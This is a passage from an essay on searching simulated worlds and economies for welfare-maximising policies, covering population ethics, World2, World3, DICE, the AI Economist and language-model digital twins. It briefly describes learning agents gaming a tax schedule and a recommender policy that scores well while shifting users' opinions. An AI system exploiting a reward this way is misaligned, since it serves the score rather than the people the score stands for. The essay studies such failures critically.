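Some candidate futures rank higher on almost any setting of the two parameters. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2021) argue that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", which gain far more welfare from the same resources than humans do. They might be easy to copy, run much faster than a brain, and feel pleasures beyond the human range. In Barrington's example, a million such beings replace a hundred humans, and each is ten times as happy as the humans were. The replacement would multiply total welfare by 100,000 and raise both the average and the welfare of the worst-off tenfold.

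The dispute about units matters a great deal here because nobody knows how to compare a digital mind's pleasure with a human's. But even if each digital mind counted only as much as one human, a million of them would have far higher total welfare than a hundred people.

A score could instead count only the people who will exist whichever policy we choose. The score would then count the humans' loss from creating the beings, but not the beings' happiness. But hardly anyone alive in 2300 will exist under every policy, so the score would ignore almost everyone living then, even if a policy left them a poisoned planet. Eckersley notes that systems that learn by pooling existing people's preferences may already tend towards this approach, and could end up with a "dictatorship of the present".

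### Endless futures

Adding up welfare also fails to rank worlds if the future may never end. Growiec and Prettner point out that, without discounting, a future in which humanity survives forever has infinite value. A world that gains 2 units of welfare every year therefore has the same infinite total as a world that gains 1. A policy with a 99 per cent chance of an endless good future also has the same expected total as a policy with a 1 per cent chance, because infinity multiplied by either probability is still infinite.

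Discounting makes the totals finite, but at 2 per cent a year, a person living 500 years from now counts for about a twenty-thousandth as much as a person today. We could instead compare running totals and see which world stays ahead. This correctly ranks a world with 2 units of welfare a year above a world with 1, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. If one world's yearly welfare goes 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on, and another's goes 2, 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on, the lead changes every year forever.

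### Acting without knowing which view is right

Someone unsure whether to use total or average welfare could give each view a probability and add up the weighted scores. At 50 per cent each, World A scores 44 and World B scores 62. A would rank first only if the average view had a probability above 91 per cent, and that threshold is so high only because totals are bigger numbers than averages. If both populations were a million times larger, the average would have almost no influence. Eckersley therefore argues that a fixed exchange rate between a total and an average makes no sense.

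We could rescale each view so that it gives 0 to the worst candidate and 1 to the best. Suppose the average view has a probability of 55 per cent. With only A and B on the list, A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Now add World C, where nine people are at 12 and one is at 1. C has the highest average, so A's rescaled average falls to 0.58 and its combined score to 0.32, below B's 0.45. C comes first overall, but adding it also reverses the order of A and B, so the ranking would depend on which other worlds the generator proposed. This breaks one of Arrow's conditions.

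Eckersley also discusses a "parliament" in which theories vote against each other. In a related approach, the theories bargain. We multiply each theory's gain over the present situation and choose the option with the largest product. The result doesn't depend on the units each theory uses, but it does depend on the starting point. If the present world has 20 people at 3.5, A gains 10 in total welfare and 4.5 in average welfare, and beats B by 45 to 25. If the present world instead has 35 people at 2, the total is still 70, but B wins by 100 to 60. It is hard to see why the better of two distant futures should depend on how many people live today.

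Bounded scores limit how much any one consideration can contribute. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would give up a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction whether or not welfare has an upper limit. The limit has more effect on how much risk the planner would accept for faster growth. Suppose welfare is $u=1-1/c$, where $c$ is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. Raising $c$ from 100 to 1,000 increases welfare only from 0.99 to 0.999. If extinction counts as zero, a planner facing a single gamble would accept at most a 0.9 per cent chance of extinction for that gain. With logarithmic welfare, which has no upper limit, the planner would accept up to a one-in-three chance.

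Putting a ceiling on total welfare makes the score insensitive to large differences near the top. When the total is already close to the ceiling, saving another billion lives adds almost nothing. The ceiling changes only how much risk is worth taking. It doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion, because the world with the higher total still gets the higher score.

Eckersley would let the system leave some pairs of worlds unranked. He proves that when several principles together rank worlds in a circle, at least two of the comparisons in it have to become uncertain. If only one were uncertain, the other comparisons would still settle it. Arrhenius's conditions remain unsatisfied, since they require one option to be at least as good as the other, but the system no longer has to contradict any of them outright.

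If the leading candidates are not ranked against each other, the search has no highest-scoring policy to return. Eckersley suggests that the system could ask a human supervisor, choose at random, look for an option that is clearly better, or do nothing, but he considers none of these ideal. Doing nothing also leads to a future with a particular number of people, so it is another candidate and may be just as hard to rank.

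## What happened when world models and simulated economies were searched

Although philosophers haven't agreed on a welfare score, modellers since the early 1970s have repeatedly chosen one, searched a model of the world or of an economy, and published the best policy they found. Some of them, or their critics, then changed the model or the score to see whether the same policy still looked good.

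### World2 and a policy chosen by hand

Jay Forrester, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), prepared a small model of the world for a conference in July 1970. The model, World2, follows five quantities: population, capital investment, the share of capital used in agriculture, pollution and natural resources. Each affects the others. For example, the death rate doubles if pollution reaches 20 times its 1970 level and rises tenfold if it reaches 60 times. The simulation starts in 1900, and Forrester adjusted it to match estimated conditions in 1970. His index of quality of life multiplies four factors that reflect material living standards, crowding, food and pollution.

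*Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) describes a basic run in which quality of life peaks in the 1950s and dwindling resources later shrink the population. Forrester then tried obvious remedies. When he cut the use of resources by 75 per cent, industry kept growing until a pollution crisis reduced the population to a sixth of its peak within 20 years. Raising the rate of investment by 20 per cent also led to a pollution crisis. In a run heading for such a crisis, halving the pollution from industry delayed it by 20 years, but by then the population was 25 per cent larger.

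Better farming didn't help for long either. In one run from MIT's *Solutions to Assignment #14* (1999), a set of worked exercises on World2, agriculture becomes 25 per cent more productive. Quality of life rises at first, but the population also grows faster, and by 2020 quality of life is slightly lower than it would have been without the improvement.

In Forrester's preferred future, five normal rates fall in 1970: investment by 40 per cent, births and pollution by 50 per cent each, resource use by 75 per cent and food production by 20 per cent. The population then stabilises, pollution stays near its 1970 level and quality of life rises by about half. A similar combination in the MIT exercises cuts births by only 30 per cent and also avoids the crises. Choosing between the two would require a score for each whole run, because an index that changes every year can be higher under one policy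 in 2000 and under the other in 2080.

### Searching World2 for an optimum

Burns and Malone (1974), in *Optimization Techniques Applied to the Forrester Model of the World*, showed two ways to search World2. The first looks for the best constant settings, such as a permanent cut in the birth rate, and the second uses the calculus of variations to find the best path over time. They suggested that a search could also help judge whether the model was valid and useful.

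A Dutch project called Global Dynamics shows why this was a good suggestion. One of its groups, Olsder and Strijbos (1974), in *World Dynamics*, optimised a simplified World2 by dynamic programming, a method that breaks a long problem into a series of shorter ones. At Eindhoven University of Technology, de Jong and Dercksen optimised both a simplified version and the complete model. Their planner could divide the output of industry and services between consumption, birth control, reinvestment, pollution control and the protection of resources. The project's standard score for the complete model can be written as

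$$J=\int_{1970}^{2100}Q\,P\,dt+10\,P_{2100}-\frac12P_{1970}\frac{S_{2100}}{S_0}+100\,P_{1970}\frac{R_{2100}}{R_{1970}}$$

Here $Q$ is quality of life, $P$ is population, $S$ is pollution, $S_0$ is a standard level of pollution slightly above the 1970 level, and $R$ is the remaining stock of resources. The integral expresses the total view from population ethics, with quality of life in place of welfare. The other three terms are proxies for everything that happens after 2100.

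These terms contain large ethical judgements. Each person alive in 2100 adds as much to the score as ten years of life at a quality of 1, even if that person is miserable. Leaving the 1970 stock of resources untouched would add as much as 100 years of such life for the whole 1970 population. Pollution at 40 times the standard level, about as bad as the worst of Forrester's crises, would subtract only 20 years' worth. A planner who cared more about air quality after 2100 would need a larger penalty for pollution, and the search might then return a different policy.

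The simplified model was cheaper to run because it replaced Forrester's curves with straight lines and held agriculture's share of capital constant. Without any controls, it reproduced his results quite well. But its optimal policy turned out to be "quite different" from that of the complete model, and de Jong and Dercksen traced much of the difference to a single line in the program. The death rate was multiplied by

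$$2.6-1.6\times\text{living standard}$$

where the living standard was roughly 1 in 1970. Above 1.625 this factor is negative, so fewer than zero people die. At a living standard of 2, with pollution at its 1970 level, negative deaths would add about 1.7 per cent to the population every year. The ordinary run had given no sign of trouble, but the error had a large influence on the optimum. De Jong and Dercksen kept the simplified model only as a test problem for comparing algorithms.

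The complete model didn't have this fault, but its optimum was also far from anything in the basic run. The material living standard near the optimum was about 12 times its 1970 level, whereas in the run plotted in the MIT exercises it never rises above 1.2 times that level. A model that matches the past can still be badly wrong about a world that rich, and there are no historical data from such a world to check it against.

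The planner could allow such growth partly because its controls were extremely effective. Near the optimum, spending 1 per cent of non-agricultural output on birth control would cut births by about 95 per cent, and spending 10 per cent on pollution control would cut new pollution by about 78 per cent. The researchers had assumed these effects. They had also confined reinvestment to between 19.8 and 24.2 per cent of output to stop the search from producing unrealistic values. Forrester had concluded from World2 that the world should stop growing, but with different controls and a different equation for investment, the search ended in a far richer world. The recommended future therefore depended heavily on which controls the modellers gave the planner.

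### The objections of 1976

Two replies to this kind of work appeared in the same issue of an engineering journal in March 1976. Reggiani (1976), in *Comments on "On Optimization Techniques Applied to the Forrester Model"*, disputed the criterion that Burns and Malone had used and suggested an alternative. Naill (1976), in *Optimizing Models of Social Systems*, objected more broadly. He took one "optimal" set of policies for Forrester's model and varied the model's assumptions and the long-term objective. He concluded that the normal uncertainties of modelling a society "make the search for an optimal policy unwarranted", and that modellers can confidently explore only such a system's general behaviour.

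The usefulness of a search depends on how badly its optimum performs when the model is wrong. Suppose the best pollution tax is $30 in one version of a model and $60 in another. If a $45 tax scores within 1 per cent of the best in both, the search was useful even though it didn't find a unique answer. If the $30 tax leads to collapse in the second version, relying on a search of the first was dangerous. World2 looks closer to the second case. Forrester turned a gradual decline into a catastrophe by changing one assumption about how fast people use resources, and nobody in 1970 could have known the right value for the next century.

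Naill's objection also counts against Forrester's own policy, because a policy chosen by hand relies on the same uncertain assumptions as an optimised one. The general pattern that relieving one limit on growth tends to bring on another is less vulnerable to this objection, but it also comes from a model whose value for policy was disputed at the time. In a RAND critique, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and his colleague Dennis Meadows had overstated how suitable their model was as a policy tool.

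Forty years later, Vierhaus, Fügenschuh and colleagues returned to World2 in *Modern Nonlinear Optimization Techniques for Optimal Control of System Dynamics Models* (2015), using algorithms that can handle thousands of variables. The optimisation methods in the existing software they reviewed could usually handle only 20 to 50, so modellers mostly searched for a few constant settings. The new search could vary a policy over time. They also set a fixed budget for intervention, because a planner who can halve births or pollution for free has no reason to limit either intervention.

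Vierhaus and colleagues found a policy that significantly improved on Forrester's published run "towards a global equilibrium" without costing more. This is good evidence for Snower's claim that people who write scenarios by hand overlook better ones. It doesn't answer Naill, because a policy that beats Forrester's in World2 might not do so in a different model. *Using white-box nonlinear optimization methods in system dynamics policy improvement*, a related paper, recommends this kind of search for modelling "actors with a global perspective", but no such actor controls the world's birth rate or investment, so it is unclear who would carry out the policy.

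### DICE and the price of the future

Searching for an optimum became routine in climate economics. One of the first models of this kind was DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus introduced in 1992 and has since revised several times. The planner in DICE decides how much to invest and how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions. Cutting them costs money now, and not cutting them leads to warming that damages the economy later. The 2007 version, which Brechet, Camacho and Veliov (2010) use in *Model predictive control, the economy, and the issue of global warming*, maximises the discounted utility of consumption over time. In its usual form, the score is

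$$W=\sum_t\frac{L_t\,u(c_t)}{(1+\rho)^t}$$

where $L_t$ is the population in period $t$, $c_t$ is consumption per person, $u$ turns consumption into welfare, and $\rho$ is the rate at which the planner discounts welfare merely because it comes later.

Extra money in the future gets discounted for a second reason as well. If people will be richer, another dollar will do less for them. Suppose the value of an extra dollar is proportional to $c^{-\eta}$, so that a larger $\eta$ means it falls faster as people get richer. If consumption grows at a rate $g$, a dollar in year $t$ is worth about $e^{-(\rho+\eta g)t}$ today. The discount rate on money is therefore

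$$r=\rho+\eta g$$

Only $g$ is a forecast. Both $\rho$ and $\eta$ involve ethical judgements, the first about people who live later and the second about people who are richer or poorer.

Small changes in $r$ matter a great deal because warming lasts so long. Here is an invented case. A tonne of carbon dioxide does $1 of damage this year, and the damage grows by 1 per cent a year forever. Its value today is

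$$\int_0^\infty e^{0.01t}e^{-rt}\,dt=\frac{1}{r-0.01}$$

With $g$ at 1.5 per cent and $\eta$ at 1, a planner who sets $\rho$ at 0.5 per cent gets $r=2$ per cent and values the harm from a tonne at $100. A planner who sets $\rho$ at 3.5 per cent gets $r=5$ per cent and values the harm at $25. Each sets a carbon price equal to their estimate of the harm.

The prices lead to different amounts of warming. Suppose avoiding the first tonne of emissions costs nothing and the cost rises steadily to $200 for the last one. A price of $100 justifies cutting half of emissions, and a price of $25 justifies cutting an eighth. Warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions. If the world would otherwise warm by another 2°C, the first planner accepts 1°C and the second accepts 1.75°C, even though they agree about the climate, the economy and the cost of clean energy.

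DICE is more complicated than this, but discounting affects its carbon price in the same way. Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard (2026) note in *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* that DICE's objective and its treatment of future generations remain contested. Those disputes can be hard to separate from disputes about science. In the example, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent doubles the carbon price, and so does doubling the damage estimate. Someone who sees only the price can't tell which one the modeller changed.

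An optimal path also depends on the assumption that the planner controls everybody. Brechet and colleagues relax this assumption in their version of DICE, where people may do what makes sense for them individually even if it isn't best for the world as a whole.

### The AI Economist's two-level search

In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues search for an income tax in a simulated economy. The agents adapt to the current tax in an inner loop, and a planner improves the tax in an outer loop. Training can easily become unstable because each side is learning to respond to something that keeps changing. If the planner tries very high taxes early on, the agents may learn that work doesn't pay and stop working, which leaves the planner with little information about moderate taxes. The researchers therefore trained the agents without taxes first and introduced taxes gradually. They also tested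 the method on a much simpler economy, where the best tax can be calculated from economic theory, and the planner found a similar one. This is a useful check on the search method, but it can't show that the larger economy is realistic.

In the larger economy, the researchers compared the learned tax with no tax, a version of the United States federal schedule, and the Saez tax. The project's 2020 paper reported that the learned tax beat the Saez tax by 16 per cent on equality times productivity, which was about half its gain over no tax. The 2021 paper covers several layouts of the simulated world, with four or ten agents, and adds the welfare score that gives less weight to richer agents. The 16 per cent therefore applies to one set of conditions and one score, and other accounts of the project can give different figures without contradicting it. There is also no particular reason to expect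 a planner trained on one score to do well on the other, since the choice of score changes how the Saez and federal taxes rank.

Some of the learning agents also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one tax year and little in the next, which a model with fixed behaviour would not have shown. Suppose the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 20 per cent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax, while one that earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 60. The learned tax kept its advantage despite this avoidance.

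Letting the agents adapt to the tax makes the result more robust than assuming people will carry on as before, but only against the kinds of gaming the agents could discover. They couldn't hide income or lobby for a tax break. To test a learned tax, researchers could hold it fixed, give the agents a new option such as moving abroad, and let them learn again. If the tax then scored worse than the Saez tax, its advantage would have depended on the agents not having that option.

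### World3, searched in 2026

World3, the larger successor to World2, connects population, capital, agriculture, resources and pollution. It was the basis of *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that made this kind of modelling famous. None of World3's eleven published scenarios was designed to be optimal by a stated criterion, according to the abstract of *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models*.

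Costa-Alves and colleagues rewrote World3 so that a computer can calculate how a slight change in any input would affect the score. The search can then adjust the inputs in the direction that raises the score, instead of trying settings at random. It chooses the shares of industrial output that go to agriculture, consumption and services in each decade from 2010 to 2100, 30 numbers in all, and industry reinvests the rest.

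The researchers regard the choice of objective as contested, so they used two. The first is a Human Welfare Index that combines life expectancy, education and income. World3 doesn't model schools, so they assumed that education depends directly on industrial output per person. Each part of the index levels off at high values, so the search can't keep raising income to make up for short lives. They multiplied the index by population and added up the results over the century, which again amounts to a version of the total view. The second objective is to keep down humanity's ecological footprint, which is the land needed for farming, cities, industry and absorbing pollution, relative to the land available on Earth.

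Both objectives discount the future by 2 per cent a year, so welfare 50 years away counts for a little over a third as much as welfare at the start, and welfare 100 years away for about 14 per cent as much. Costa-Alves and colleagues accept that the position of the trade-off curve is partly a value judgement, because a lower rate would shift the whole curve towards the long term.

The search produced 18 main policies along the Pareto front between welfare and footprint. Moving from the policy with the most welfare to the one with the smallest footprint reduces the footprint by about a fifth and welfare by about two-fifths. The first reductions in footprint lower welfare much less than the last ones. One policy in between achieves about half of the possible reduction while keeping more than nine-tenths of the welfare. Compared with the business-as-usual run, in which World3 sets the shares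 by its built-in rules, the planner can get the same welfare with a much smaller footprint, or much more welfare with the same footprint.

The policies with the smallest footprints shrink industry, which also reduces the supply of food, so life expectancy and population fall. A search that minimises only the footprint does not penalise these losses, since fewer people need less land.

All the optimised policies invest less in industry than business as usual does. Under the most welfare-oriented policy, industry reinvests about half of its output, and this share falls to almost nothing at the other end of the front. Most of the difference goes into consumption. Slower investment means less pollution and less land conversion, but also lower output later.

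This result holds for both objectives and every compromise between them, so it doesn't seem to depend on the choice of score. It also agrees with Forrester's advice, based on World2, to cut investment by 40 per cent. But World3 is a refinement of World2 and shares many of its assumptions, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent models would be.

### Where World3 doesn't fit the past

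Before searching, Costa-Alves and colleagues adjusted 54 of World3's constants to fit 22 series of historical data for 1960 to 2020. The adjusted model matched total population and life expectancy to within 5 or 6 per cent. But 14 of the 22 series were about population, and every series counted equally, so the fit depended mostly on population data.

Other parts of the model did worse. Industrial output per person grows too slowly after the 2000s because World3 has no way for productivity to improve by itself. Its pollution variable represents long-lasting toxic chemicals, but the researchers had to compare it with carbon dioxide data, and the model leaves out how the atmosphere, oceans and land exchange carbon. Its stock of natural resources can only shrink, although known reserves grew over the period because people discovered more than they used. The paper contradicts itself on arable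 land, first reporting that the model misses the recent levelling-off and later that the model reproduces it well.

The most worrying gap is in how pollution affects death rates. Pollution between 1970 and 2020 stayed below the level at which it starts to kill people in World3, so calibrating the model to historical data couldn't test how strong this effect is. Yet the search relies on this effect to weigh industrial growth against pollution in a century when pollution may pass that level.

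Several of these faults could make investment in industry look worse than it is. If investment raises productivity in the real world but not in the model, the model underestimates its benefits. World3 also can't replace a scarce resource or a dirty technology with a better one, so its planner can't invest in cleaner industry. The score stops in 2100 and doesn't count the value of factories still standing then, which makes investment late in the century look wasteful. The 2100 cutoff can also make industry look better than it is, because the score ignores the later harm from pollution left over then. The finding may still be right, but the fact that it holds across 18 policies adds little support, since all 18 come from the same model with the same faults.

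Costa-Alves and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the method, and they consider World3 too simple to guide practical environmental policy. They also list assumptions they didn't test, including a 25-year delay that smooths every policy change, so that only a third of a new decision has taken effect after ten years. The delay imitates the inertia of real economies, but it also rules out abrupt changes, such as the sudden cut in food production that begins Snower's best path.

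When the researchers searched for the most welfare or the smallest footprint from fifteen starting points, the best result matched that of a single search that began from business as usual. This suggests that the search wasn't missing a better policy within the model. When they fitted the constants to history, the best of the fifteen starts reduced the error only from 0.826 to 0.803, and the results confirmed that the problem has more than one local optimum. Different sets of constants may therefore fit the past about equally well but predict different futures, and the researchers calculated the front from one set.

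Checking the others would now take little computing time. In the 1970s de Jong and Dercksen had to simplify World2 to save computer time. The whole World3 study, from fitting the constants to tracing the front, now takes about four minutes on one processor core. A single search for the most welfare took 29 seconds, so repeating it for 1,000 versions of the model would take about eight hours. Running each "best" policy in the other 999 versions would then show how much welfare it loses. Adding productivity growth to some of those versions would show whether investing less in industry is still good advice.

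## Can a simulation show how real people would fare?

World3 represents humanity with a few aggregate figures, such as population and industrial output per person. A search that ranks futures by how individuals fare needs a model of individuals, and many researchers now use language models to simulate them. Before using such a simulation to choose a policy, a government should know whether the simulated people behave as real people do, whether they would still do so under a policy nobody has tried, and whether anything in the simulation measures welfare. A model might predict exactly how many people would take a second job after a tax rise without showing whether they would be better or worse off.

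### Simulated people and digital twins

A language model continues a piece of text. To simulate a person, researchers give it a description, called a persona, such as a 45-year-old nurse who dislikes risk, and ask what this person would do. The persona need not match a real person. A digital twin represents a particular human, and its task, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), is to answer new questions as that human would. Some researchers put the person's earlier answers in the prompt, and others train the model further on large collections of human responses.

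Early tests looked encouraging. One team made simulated twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on a standard social survey. Relative accuracy allows for people not always repeating their own answers. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers when asked again, a twin that matches 68 per cent of their answers has a relative accuracy of 85 per cent.

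More recent results are less favourable. *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, a Science News article (Gupta, 2026), reports that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large scale. The twins were based on an existing dataset of Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, which took each person almost two and a half hours to complete. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, registered their measures in advance, and gave the twins the same questions. The studies involved 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article.

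One measure was accuracy, which is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The other measure was the correlation across people, which shows whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also tended to give higher answers.

| Information given to the language model | Accuracy | Correlation |
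|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A language model given no information about the person achieved nearly nine-tenths of the twins' improvement over random answers. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts made no significant difference to accuracy. It did help the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

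The correlation can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods are wrong by one point each time, but only the twins put the two people in the right order.

The interview study reported a much higher correlation, but it compared each person's answers across questions. Suppose everyone likes clean water and hates traffic jams. A twin built with no information about Ann will still correlate highly with her answers if it rates clean water high and traffic jams low, but its ratings won't show whether she minds traffic more than Bob does.

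*Who are you?* (2026) observes that a model can match a population and still mispredict individuals. Matching the population might be enough for a government setting a national tax, even if the model can't predict what Ann in particular would do. But the twins' averages were wrong too. They differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues estimate is roughly the error expected from asking only ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't remove errors that they all share.

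The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Suppose three people's satisfaction is 2, 5 and 8, and their twins answer 4, 5 and 6. The average is correct, but a score based only on the worst-off person would be 4 instead of 2. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, so a simulation of this kind could be least reliable for the people a prioritarian score weights most.

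Some of the errors would also bias a search. The twins were more willing than the humans to pay taxes to improve everyone's healthcare, and they were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. A search that relied on their answers would overestimate human support for either policy.

Switching to other language models did not fix this. Peng and colleagues got their main results from GPT-4.1, but they also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a model that other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour. None had a correlation above 0.232, which GPT-4.1 reached with less randomness in its answers. This doesn't rule out a better method of building twins. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds a similar problem when models predict people's personality scores from their writing. Many models' predictions stayed close to what is typical of people in general,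 which can keep the average error low without capturing anything about the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

### Populations of millions and billions

Other projects have focused on scale. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person on Earth, for testing websites, chatbots and other products. Each persona can have up to 1,290 attributes, from age to appetite for risk. A program creates most of the personas by drawing attributes at random, one at a time, using rules about which attributes go together. Other personas come from real sources such as Wikipedia biographies and survey responses.

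In one test, the researchers gave agents one of two opposite traits, and a language model judged that they behaved accordingly in 366 of 400 trials. This tests whether an agent follows its instructions, rather than whether real people with that trait would act the same way. An agent told to be impatient may abandon a slow website, as the judge expects, while real impatient people put up with it because they need to renew a passport. Li, Hao and colleagues make this distinction themselves, and say that human studies are still needed before anyone applies the results to real populations or important decisions.

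The released sample of about a million personas also matches published population figures only approximately, and only on age, region, gender and whether people live in cities. It could have the right numbers of old people and city-dwellers but the wrong number of old people in cities.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S²-MAS*, compared their simulated households with real answers. They built 500 million household personas from survey data and trained a small model on 2.93 million examples, mostly of people's answers to questions about money. For people left out of the training data, the model predicted 74.6 per cent of answers correctly. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have been right 71.8 per cent of the time.

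That comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because guessing the most common answer never identifies anyone unusual. On a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, the model's lead was larger, 38.4 to 32.2. Information about the household also helped, with accuracy in a smaller test at 74.4 per cent with the right profile and 71.2 per cent with none. GPT-6 Astra, a far larger general-purpose model, scored 69.3 per cent on a sample where the specialised model scored 74.7, so greater general ability doesn't automatically make a model better at this task.

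The researchers then asked 12 million simulated households whether they would borrow to make a large purchase. Raising both the price of the purchase and the credit limit from 20,000 to 30,000 yuan increased average spending over the next year by 2,887 yuan. All 2.36 million households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase at both prices, though some real households like these would surely have bought it.

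In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers gave the same model the same scenarios in English and in Chinese. A 50 per cent increase in the price and credit limit raised average spending by about 17,100 yuan in English and 1,200 yuan in Chinese. A government relying on these figures would therefore expect an effect about 14 times as large if it ran the simulation in English.

There is also one comparison with the actual spending of 1,060 households. A larger model from the same project had an average error 3.4 per cent smaller than that of a formula that assumes perfectly rational households, but the model's average forecast was still almost 20 per cent too low.

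### Policies that nobody has tried

All these tests concern how people behave under conditions much like the ones in the data. A search for better policies involves conditions that don't exist yet, and people may behave differently once the policy changes. This problem is known as the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas.

Suppose 100 people each owe 10 in tax. Ninety pay on time and ten evade, so the government collects 900. A planner considers an annual amnesty that lets evaders settle late for half of what they owe. If everyone behaves as before, the government collects 950, and the search ranks the amnesty above the current policy. But once people know that an amnesty comes every year, some who used to pay on time will wait for it. The data showed no sign of this because nobody had ever had a reason to wait. If half of the 90 wait, 45 people pay 10 and 55 pay 5, and the government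 collects only 725.

The AI Economist's agents could have learned to wait if its programmers had made waiting possible. Simulated people based on language models might wait without any new programming, because the models were trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to incentives. This is the best reason to prefer these simulated people to a statistical model of past behaviour.

But a simulation can also look better than it is because its language model has read about the behaviour being tested. People often stick with whatever option is already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment, which the language model had probably read about, but none in a newly designed one. An untried policy is more like the new experiment, so reproducing famous results is weak evidence that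 a simulation can guide a search among untried policies.

In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) tried to predict how people in the United Arab Emirates would move around during the COVID-19 pandemic. They gave a language model ten personas, the date and a number from 0 to 100 for the strictness of the government's rules. For each persona, the model estimated the probability of activities such as going to work or visiting a park. They averaged these estimates and converted them into predicted changes in movement, using a straight-line formula for each of six categories. They fitted the formulas to data from the first year and tested the system on data from October 2021 onwards.

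The simulation's average error was 25.8 percentage points, about a fifth lower than the 32.5 for a conventional statistical method. But it did worse in three of the six categories, and its overall advantage came entirely from workplaces, where the conventional method was wrong by 70 points. Without workplaces, the simulation's average error would have been 29.4 points and the conventional method's 24.9.

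Much of the accuracy also came from the fitted formulas, since the average error without them was 78.3. The formulas describe how the model's estimates related to real movement in the first year of the pandemic, and that relationship could change if people grew tired of the rules. The language model was much newer than the pandemic, so its training data may have included what people did.

Koaik and colleagues varied the strictness of the rules on one day in April 2020 to see what the system would predict under other policies. At the actual level of 90, the model predicted that 93 per cent of people would stay at home. At 60 the figure was 73 per cent, and at 100 it was 95 per cent. These results are plausible, as the researchers say, but they could check only plausibility, because nobody knows how many people would really have stayed at home at 60. That is a weak test, since a wrong model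 could easily predict that stricter rules keep more people at home.

### PolicySim's search inside a simulated platform

*PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses a program to search for the best policy. The simulation imitates a social media platform such as X or Weibo. Each simulated user is a small language model, trained on real users' posts and actions, with a profile, a memory and a list of accounts it follows. The policy determines which posts to recommend to whom, or how widely each user's posts spread.

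The search uses a contextual bandit, a method that repeatedly picks an option, observes the reward, and divides its choices between options that have worked well and options with little data. One experiment aimed to get people who disagreed about anti-abortion legislation to interact without hostility. The reward for showing a user a post was higher if the user and the post's author had opposing views and the user engaged with the post, and lower if the user's reaction was toxic.

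The share of interactions between people with opposing views rose from 4 to 56 per cent, while measured toxicity fell by about 30 per cent. In another experiment, the search reduced the share of misinformation from 40 to 24 per cent. These improvements are large, but they were shown only in the simulator on which the search had trained.

The researchers checked the simulator by measuring how closely its posts resembled real ones, whether it predicted users' actions, and whether agents recognised their own posts. The simulator predicted about 66 per cent of actions correctly, against 61 per cent for the same language model without the extra training, although the results varied widely. Another language model judged how natural the agents seemed. To test the platform as a whole, the researchers fed in news of the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the United States, and found that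 average opinion moved as they expected.

These checks concern behaviour under existing recommendation rules, so they don't test whether real users would react to the new rules as the agents did. A platform could find out by trying the policy on a small group of users and comparing the results with the simulator's prediction, but Huang and colleagues present the method as a way to assess policies before such trials.

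The policy was meant to encourage conversation, but it also shifted the simulated population towards one side of the abortion debate. Average opinion moved from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 (opposed to the legislation) to 1 (in favour). Many people would object strongly if a real platform did this, but the reward did not take the shift into account, and the policy still received the highest score.

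### Where could a program find welfare?

Even a simulation that predicted all of this correctly would not show whether people were better off. The agents in the AI Economist value coins and dislike labour because its designers programmed them to. A search that adds up the agents' rewards therefore relies on the designers' assumptions about welfare.

These assumptions can't be fully tested by watching how agents behave. If a programmer added 100 to every agent's reward at each step of a fixed-length run, the agents would behave exactly as before, because the bonus doesn't depend on what they do. Behaviour alone therefore can't show where zero welfare lies, and a score based on total welfare needs that zero point to compare populations of different sizes.

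A program could instead ask its simulated people how satisfied they are. An answer of "8 out of 10" from a language model is a guess at what a person of that kind would write. It has all the problems of a satisfaction survey, plus the errors of the simulation. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins did worse on questions where some answers are more socially acceptable, and seemed to favour those answers. Questions about happiness may well have the same problem.

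Economists often infer welfare from choices, on the assumption that people choose what is good for them. That assumption matters in the experiment with 12 million households. When the price and credit limit rose, households bought more, so a score based on their choices or consumption would go up. But after a year they owed 2,072 yuan more on average, and the share that had defaulted on a loan had risen by 1.7 percentage points. The simulation records every payment, but a person has to judge whether the purchases were worth the debt.

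In principle, a program could estimate welfare from the internal states of a very detailed simulated mind. That would require a theory of which states feel good or bad, and if any of them did feel bad, running the search could cause suffering. Most modellers use outside measurements such as income and life expectancy, which are easier to check against real data but leave out other parts of welfare.

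### Hibbard's test for an AI system's values

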